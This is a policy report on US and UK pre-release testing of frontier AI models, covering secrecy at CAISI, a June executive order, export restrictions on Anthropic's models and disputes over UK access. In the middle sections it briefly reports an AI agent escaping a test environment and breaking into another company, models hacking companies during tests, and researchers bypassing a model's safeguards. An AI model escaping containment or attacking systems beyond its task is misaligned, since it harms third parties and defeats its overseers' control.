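On 26 June, Budd became the first member of Congress known to object, more than a month before the August inquiries that the Associated Press describes. In a letter, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

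Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, after the administration had made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their main concern was how the administration decides to restrict a model. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes them as warning that a "black-box" process could drive customers at home and abroad towards Chinese models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that testing ultimately needs a statute.

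Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked about the reports in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He requested the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's assessments and for removing the documents on its agreements with companies, and asked for a reply by 1 September (Khanna, 2026).

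Khanna also criticized what CAISI had published, citing reports that it had stopped releasing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Neither of the July assessments lists such findings among its main results. The Action Plan called for CAISI to test for both and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording lets officials withhold results, but it doesn't explain why they would hide evidence that a rival's models spread propaganda, since publishing it would seem to suit the administration's aims. CAISI may not have run propaganda tests on Kimi K3, because its tests of that model covered only cyber capabilities.

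No public answer to either August letter is known. As a member of the House minority, Khanna could not compel the department to reply.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the White House's testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. At the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The dispute was over the rules for testing, which are less sensitive than the results.

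### Is the secrecy justified?

Some secrecy is reasonable. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the June order arose from concern that frontier models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. A detailed report on such a model could show a criminal which requests succeed. It could also show a foreign developer what its American rivals have achieved, and the developer could train its next model on any test questions in the report. Companies might hand over fewer models if they expected the government to publish every weakness.

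How long a finding stays dangerous depends on what the testers found. Once a company has repaired a faulty safeguard, publishing the flaw carries little risk. OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws eight weeks after the product's launch, when it had already fixed them. But if testers find that a model has a dangerous capability, there may be nothing to repair. Safeguards only make the capability harder to reach, so a public account of it could help attackers for as long as people can use the model.

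The concern about attackers may explain why CAISI published reports on Chinese models but not on American ones. Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, so they learn little from a government report on it. Businesses, however, can use the report to decide against adopting the model, and Budd credited CAISI's work on DeepSeek with helping companies avoid unsafe products. A CAISI report on an unreleased American model might be the only outside source of information about it, which would make the report much more useful to an attacker.

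This reasoning does not cover everything that officials withheld. The announcement they removed in May named three companies, described in broad terms what they had agreed to, and gave the number of evaluations, but it contained no test results or technical detail. The White House framework allows more secrecy, since neither the government nor the companies have to reveal whether a model went through it, according to CBS News. It is hard to see how a criminal could use the fact that a test took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called for disclosure.

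Unless that fact is published, people cannot tell whether the government is testing every model or has stopped without saying so. People also can't find out whether an official has softened a finding to please a company, which critics told the Associated Press they feared. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that the government should explain such decisions publicly because so much depends on them. No altered finding has come to light, but so little is published that one probably wouldn't.

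Publication would be an imperfect check, because officials can alter a report before they release it. The check is stronger when other people can repeat the tests or have their own copy of the results. Outsiders can repeat tests that use public benchmarks, at least on models they have access to. UK AISI also had its own copy of the Kimi K3 results. It had taken part in the assessment and put its name to the report, so an American official who wanted to change a score would have needed the British testers to go along with it.

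Britain also kept publishing test results for American models when CAISI had stopped, including a December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Americans who wanted to know what a government had found in their country's most advanced models had to rely on British tests.

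## The White House's own review of new models in 2026

CAISI's agreements with the companies were for research, and none of their published terms allowed a test result to delay a release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a second process, run mainly by security agencies, in which officials would examine the most capable models before developers' partners received them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export law against two models Anthropic had already released. From then on, a company that showed a model to government testers also had to consider what other officials might do about it.

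### What the June order asks of companies

In May, as CAISI was signing up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the White House was considering an order that would require approval before a company could deploy a model, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him before he postponed it. Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June.

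The order, number 14409, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for showing such models to the government. The order does not define a covered model any further. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

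A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and helps officials choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' release, although several news reports described them as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month after officials first see a model. If the partners were to receive a model on 1 October, for example, officials could start work on 1 September, and the developer might open the model to the public in November.

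A developer can decline at any step. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This protection is narrow because it limits only what officials may set up under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the restriction on Anthropic ten days later did not contradict the order. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so if an agency mishandled a model it had received under the framework, the developer would have to rely on other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act.

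The order does not mention CAISI. NIST had a consulting role while the agencies designed the process and the framework, but it is not among the bodies the NSA director consults when deciding on a particular model. CAISI kept its agreements, and with them its work on biological and chemical risks, which the order's benchmark does not cover. In cybersecurity, its work now overlapped with the new review, and a company could face two government examinations of the same model.

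In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the 2024 memoranda had left out some leading developers. It warned that the new scheme could also have gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. Companies that joined might face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The order also provided no new funding and left unclear who would do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

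*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" and as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. But CAISI had already run such tests under Trump. For the first time, the president himself had ordered the testing and had given the main decision to an intelligence agency.

### The tests finalised in August

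Officials met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The official who confirmed this did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

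Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met in Washington on 4 August to go over the framework. Forlini (2026) described the document as a draft in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* and was unsure whether it was final, although officials had called it finished the day before. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

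The June order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is also classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it "to everyone". Only companies that take part will see the details, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating so important a technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

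The June order's phrase "as appropriate" is still the only public rule on reporting results. It sets no deadline and does not promise developers the full findings. The framework may be more specific, but only participants can see it. No company or agency has published a result from the new tests, so it is unclear whether any developer has changed a model in response to the findings.

Fortune reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. A company that cannot see the threshold does not know whether its next model will cross it. It can ask the government, but it would have to ask before learning the confidentiality terms, or join a scheme it has not read.

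The tests came just after two AI companies disclosed security failures in their own testing. In July OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The order would probably not have caught either problem, because it gives the government access only in the weeks before a model goes to trusted partners. CAISI's agreements may be more useful, since CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models.

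### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By the August meeting, Anthropic had been through two confrontations with the government. The first led to the Pentagon's supply chain designation in March, a label that can cost a supplier military business. The two sides had disagreed about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. VPNCentral's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist* (2026) notes that Anthropic sued over the designation.

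Anthropic refused to support some uses of its models, even by its own government. The opposing view is clearest in a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. It directs the national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable" and operate in line with the law and government policy. On this view, the government decides how the military uses a tool, and a supplier that adds its own limits makes the tool less dependable. The memorandum came three months after the designation, so it is evidence of the administration's general position rather than of the Pentagon's reasoning in March.

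The quarrel did not stop the government from using Anthropic's models. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed a report on 20 April that the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department were using Mythos Preview, which Reuters could not verify. The previous week, administration officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed working together for the first time since the dispute began. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, which puts the start around 21 April. It said this work involved the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department (including CAISI) and national security agencies.

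### The ban on access by foreign nationals

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. American export law allows this because it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter lacked specifics about the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce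 Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government based its case on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Officials believed that this could give ordinary users Mythos's abilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). If so, the concern was serious, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public to stop criminals using it to exploit software flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

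Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. This is a good argument if the tests were fair, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new is a weak reason for a recall. But the account comes from the company whose product was off the market, and the government has not published its own evidence.

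Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but argued that this power should come from a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every developer's models were recalled over narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would halt, because no developer can block every bypass.

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

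On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Twenty-eight days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory preclearance. According to The AZB, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future releases. The department kept the right to bring back licensing if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

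### Whether CAISI kept testing

| Date in 2026 | State of the dispute | Evidence about testing |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Nothing specific to that month |
| April | Anthropic and the White House resume talks | Reports that the NSA uses Mythos Preview, which is not the same as a CAISI test |
| 5 May | The lawsuits continue | NIST announces that Anthropic has renegotiated its testing agreement |
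| Weeks before 9 June | No new restriction yet | US government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 to 30 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models | CAISI tests the new safeguards |

The last row is the strongest evidence because its date is easy to establish. After the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks it over 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding. On 30 June it wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The new safeguards did not exist before the ban, so CAISI must have tested them while its own department was restricting the model.

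CAISI, which stopped publishing most of its work that month, has not published its own account of this. Anthropic had an obvious interest in quoting a favourable government opinion, but inventing one would have been risky because the Commerce Department could have contradicted the company and had just reserved the right to restrict it again.

If CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong, its opinion either came too late to prevent the ban or failed to persuade the officials who imposed it. The letter went out three days after the model's release and followed a private company's finding, so CAISI may have had no part in the decision. But by the end of June the testers were checking a repair that the developer needed to get its product back. Lutnick did not mention a CAISI result as a condition for lifting the controls, but his word "approve" suggests that technical checks carried some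 weight, at least for those weeks, in deciding whether customers could use the model.

Anthropic reports that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not name the American agency involved. The release table earlier in this report omits Fable 5. Under that table's lenient rule, the model would count as a confirmed American test, which would raise American coverage during Chris Fall's term as director of CAISI from a range of 0–100% to 50–100%.

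The agreement survived the Pentagon's designation, and testing took place during the Commerce Department's ban. There is less evidence for March to early May, so it is unclear whether CAISI was testing Anthropic's models in the first weeks after the designation. In June, Anthropic wrote of "nearly two years" of testing with American partners. That fits an unbroken relationship since the memorandum of August 2024, but the phrase would still be true if testing had paused for a few weeks.

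### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of the board will oversee the arrangement.

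None of the four commitments mentions the existing memoranda or CAISI, or gives government testers a role. A CAISI evaluation measures what a model can do, while the accord's auditor checks whether the company's controls operate as intended. An auditor could approve every control without trying to make the model help with a cyberattack. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, whereas Meta and Nvidia signed without having announced a CAISI agreement.

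The accord seems to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out, although its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. It therefore affects testing indirectly. For example, a company might offer its auditor's results alongside CAISI's to officials who want assurance before a release.

Trump presented the Super Intelligence Force as a product of the accord, but according to El Cronista, nothing published so far gives the Force a role in enforcing it. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said on television that super intelligence "is a national security issue". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and compared the government's task to its early work on aviation, when it promoted both flying and safety.

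The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which gives it until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement on 4 October. It has not published a report. The White House has released little about the group, so its charter is known from press accounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter's subjects include standards for advanced models and whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. The accounts do not mention CAISI's memoranda, but the proposed duty overlaps with them because Anthropic voluntarily promised in June to notify officials of serious bypasses. A statute could require the same of companies that have made no such promise.

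### Security agencies or a civilian body

Behind the officials' rivalry over the June order lies a real disagreement about who is best placed to judge a model.

Much of what security agencies know about attacks on real networks is secret, so an evaluator at the NSA can compare a model's exploit with methods that a NIST scientist may never have seen. An agency built for secrecy can also more easily hide its findings from foreign governments. A civilian body can borrow experts from a security agency, as US AISI did from the NSA for the o1 tests, but only if the agency has people to spare, and the civilian staff must be allowed to hear the reasons for the experts' conclusions.

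A civilian body has the advantages that it can cover biology, chemistry and the reliability of safeguards as well as hacking, and that it has less use for what it learns. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and was reportedly using Anthropic's model in April. A developer might reasonably wonder whether an agency examining its model for dangerous skills also wanted to use those skills.

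Of the companies, OpenAI has most clearly supported keeping CAISI strong. Anthropic has not taken a side. In June it promised early access to "designated government partners", leaving the government to choose them, and offered staff and computing power to help with testing. Meta and Nvidia joined the August talks without taking a public position on the question.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether each model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. As a compromise, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres don't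 depend on AI companies for money, so they would be hard for a developer to influence. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, and Anthropic, for one, might not regard them as neutral after March. The proposal would also take time and money, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

### What a power to delay does to early sharing

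A company that shares an unfinished model risks a finding that delays its launch. That risk was small under the 2024 memoranda. The events of June 2026 raised it, even though the published terms had not changed.

Developers could become less willing to share their models if officials restricted only the ones they had examined. A developer would then be better off sending a late version, or one that still refused harmful requests, and hoping that testers found little. Testers would learn less from each model, even though no one had broken an agreement.

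The government imposed the restriction on Anthropic after a private company found the bypass in the released model, even though government testers had already examined it. This showed other developers that testing before release did not protect them from a recall. Testing may still make a recall less likely, because testers can find a weakness while it is easier to fix and officials are less likely to panic about a model they know.

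If a developer believed that skipping a review carried a one in ten chance of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, its expected loss would be 1.8 days. That is much less than a 30-day wait, so the full review would not be worth it on lost days alone. The answer changes if officials do their review while the company runs its own final checks, so that the review adds only a day or two. It also changes if a day of shutdown does more harm than a day of delay, which is likely because customers who have built a model into their work would lose access to it.

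In the summer of 2026 the companies gave the government more access. Anthropic promised earlier and broader testing. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of approved partners, and Forlini reports that the government worked closely with the company before the model's public debut on 9 July. Google announced on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. But OpenAI said of the limits on GPT-5.6 that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

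Fear of a ban can make companies cooperate for a time, and officials may reasonably prefer reluctant cooperation to none. But a company that gives access out of fear will want credit for it, and will be tempted to choose what testers see with the next decision in mind. As a remedy, Anthropic proposes regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a process stable enough that its customers know whether they can count on a model.

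## British access, from Bletchley to the dispute of autumn 2026

British testers have never had the kind of power over Anthropic that the American government used in June 2026. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. UK AISI therefore gets access to a new model only if a foreign company grants it. Voluntary access was enough to keep tests going through two changes of prime minister, until the White House asked companies in 2026 to put American reviewers first.

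### What companies agreed at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. He sought a broader promise at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that November. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met the leading companies and backed a chair's statement on safety testing.

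The participants accepted that governments should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers such as threats to national security. This went further than the American commitments of July 2023, in which companies had promised testing by "independent experts" who did not have to work for a government. But the statement only summarised the meeting's conclusions. It contained no deadlines or list of models, and each company could decide what access meant.

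In an early account of their methods, staff at the AI Safety Institute wrote that they were "now putting that principle into practice". They described the evaluation of advanced AI as a "nascent" science whose best techniques were still changing, so the companies had in effect agreed to tests that were not yet fully designed.

### Slow access in early 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain what its tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if testers found a risk. The Bletchley statement had covered none of these points, though it was reasonable for companies to ask about them before letting outsiders examine an unannounced product.

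In April Politico reported, citing unnamed people, that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. OpenAI and Meta were preparing new models without having given the institute access. Anthropic had released a new family of models in March without British testing, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy a separate tester in every country and regarded the American institute as Meta's main partner.

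Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, gave a more positive account in a progress report that spring. It described "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release and promised to share more in due course. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can meet with testers many times without giving them a model. Politico's account is more informative, even though it depends on anonymous sources, because the institute did not name a company or a model.

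The first British test publicly confirmed by a company or institute came two months later, when Anthropic supplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 20 June 2024, two weeks before Sunak left office.

### An election, a new name and another prime minister

Labour's victory in July 2024 did not interrupt testing. That autumn, UK AISI tested o1-preview, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. Labour had criticised the project only for being voluntary, so the new government had no reason to drop it.

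The renaming of February 2025 looked more likely to disturb relations with companies, because it brought a stronger emphasis on crime and national security. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to Parliament on 24 February. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. On the same day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI Security Institute had tested. That September, the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

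The people in charge also changed. The AI Security Institute's website lists Adam Beaumont as director in December 2025, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete held the post. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he gave responsibility for AI to Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Narayan began attending Cabinet and worked from both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. The Cabinet Office began answering journalists' questions about the institute, which ministers had described in April as belonging to DSIT.

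Access continued through this reshuffle too. GPT-6 Astra came out about six weeks after Burnham took office, and UK AISI had tested it. Narayan's promotion probably helped, because he already knew the subject from answering for the institute in Parliament since at least January.

### Memoranda with individual companies

From 2025 the British government signed memoranda with individual companies. By then UK AISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its access cannot have begun with these memoranda.

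| Company | Date | Main subjects | What the published terms provide on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | AI in public services and the economy | Continued work with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | AI in government and business, infrastructure | A wider exchange of technical information with UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Science and public services; a separate memorandum with UK AISI on safety research | Access to the company's own models and data for joint research |
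| Microsoft | May 2026 | Testing and evaluation | An agreement similar to the one Microsoft made with CAISI |

The first two are mainly about economic cooperation. Anthropic signed on the day Kyle announced the institute's new name, and the government presented the deal as a way to improve public services. OpenAI's memorandum is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. It mentions the existing work with UK AISI but not the terms of that work, which remain private. Neither text specifies how many days the institute gets with a new model or which models qualify.

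Google DeepMind's memorandum with UK AISI goes further because it provides for sharing models. But its purpose is research, including how to monitor a model's reasoning, and researchers can do much of that work on models that are already public.

Microsoft's agreement deals most directly with testing. The company announced it on 5 May 2026 alongside its American agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, expected the agreements to include joint tests of its frontier models, assessments of their safeguards, and work to reduce national security risks and large-scale risks to public safety. The shared date suggests that Microsoft saw no conflict between the two governments in May.

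A government that wants a company's investment has something to offer in return for access to its models, but it may hesitate to complain when access is late. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a related worry in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The appointment also gave Anthropic somebody who knew Whitehall well while the company was withholding a model from the government's testers.

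### The promised law

In February 2024, while Labour was still in opposition, Kyle promised to replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory one that would require companies to share their test results. In its election manifesto that summer, the party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July repeated this aim but did not include a bill.

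Two reforms were under discussion, one to place a legal duty on companies and the other to give the testing body its own legal basis. Ministers supported both in their reply to a Commons committee, before the institute changed its name. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed, intended to consult "shortly" on rules for frontier developers, and would put the institute on a statutory footing.

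Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had done so partly because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared driving AI companies away. By June they were talking of a broader bill in a later session of Parliament. The earlier, narrower version would have required companies to give UK AISI their models for testing.

Ministers' answers then became more general. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach works for an AI system that helps a bank make loans, because a financial regulator can supervise the bank, but it does little for testing before release, when a model has no users and no regulator has a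 reason to look at it. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd answered a question about binding functions by describing the institute's research, according to the same source. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that UK AISI's findings would inform existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

Pressure for a law continued. On 4 June 2026, a speaker in the Lords called for legislation based on principles such as transparency and accountability (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In October, UK AISI was still working under voluntary agreements, and ministers had neither passed the testing duty nor formally abandoned it.

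### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a voluntary safety pledge. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online.

The complaint concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available on 25 March 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had promised to explain how they assessed their models' risks and whether outsiders, such as governments, took part. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launch and gave details of outside testing later. The complaint's signatories wanted a fixed timetable for such reports and asked Google to state which government bodies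 had tested each model, and when.

Google told Time that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI. The reply confirms British involvement at some stage, but not that it came before the launch, which was the point at issue.

The dispute was partly about what counted as release. Google had labelled the first public version "experimental" and held that full documentation could wait until general availability. But the public was already using the model, so people would have been exposed in March to a risk that testers found in April. The signatories therefore asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

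The British government could have helped to settle the matter by publishing its access dates, but it chose not to. In January 2026 an MP noted that UK AISI had received Gemini 3 early and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy may reassure companies, but it leaves Parliament unable to tell which of them keep their commitments.

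### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

British officials said more about their access in the spring of 2026, when it reflected well on them. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers told business leaders in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that UK AISI had tested the model and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

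On 16 June, four days after Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of only "a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the exchange. The minister did not distinguish Mythos Preview from June's Mythos 5, so the remark doesn't settle the Mythos Preview entry in the release table above. It does show that Anthropic was still giving UK AISI unreleased models shortly before the American restriction.

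In private, officials were less confident. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article about the later dispute from the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, summarises that report.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, together with a general-purpose model, Fable 5.1. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5.1, and all of them were American, so UK AISI had no access. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account of concern in Whitehall and within the institute. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that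 national security officials feared this was the start of a trend.

By contrast, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra that week, and the Cabinet Office cited the test as evidence that relations with companies remained good. A spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

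Reports called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but that is doubtful. Politico's reporting from April 2024 indicates that several companies, including Anthropic, had released models without a British test, and the record for Gemini 2.5 Pro is disputed. It is safer to say that Mythos 5.1 was the first known lapse in the institute's access to Anthropic's models since the company began supplying them in June 2024.

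Anthropic gave no public reason. In its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, it wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. According to Minval Politika's summary, some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back.

Press accounts do not name the parliamentary committee that received de Zoete's letter about the missing model, but it was probably the Business and Trade Committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had written to him on 7 September to complain that a meeting requested in July still had no confirmed date after almost two months. In that letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he demanded an answer by 15 September but did not mention Mythos 5.1. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the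 future of work.

In his letter, quoted by Mint, de Zoete insisted that UK AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". The institute also said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express, which suggests that Anthropic had not singled out the British testers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked the new version, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

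### Washington asks to go first

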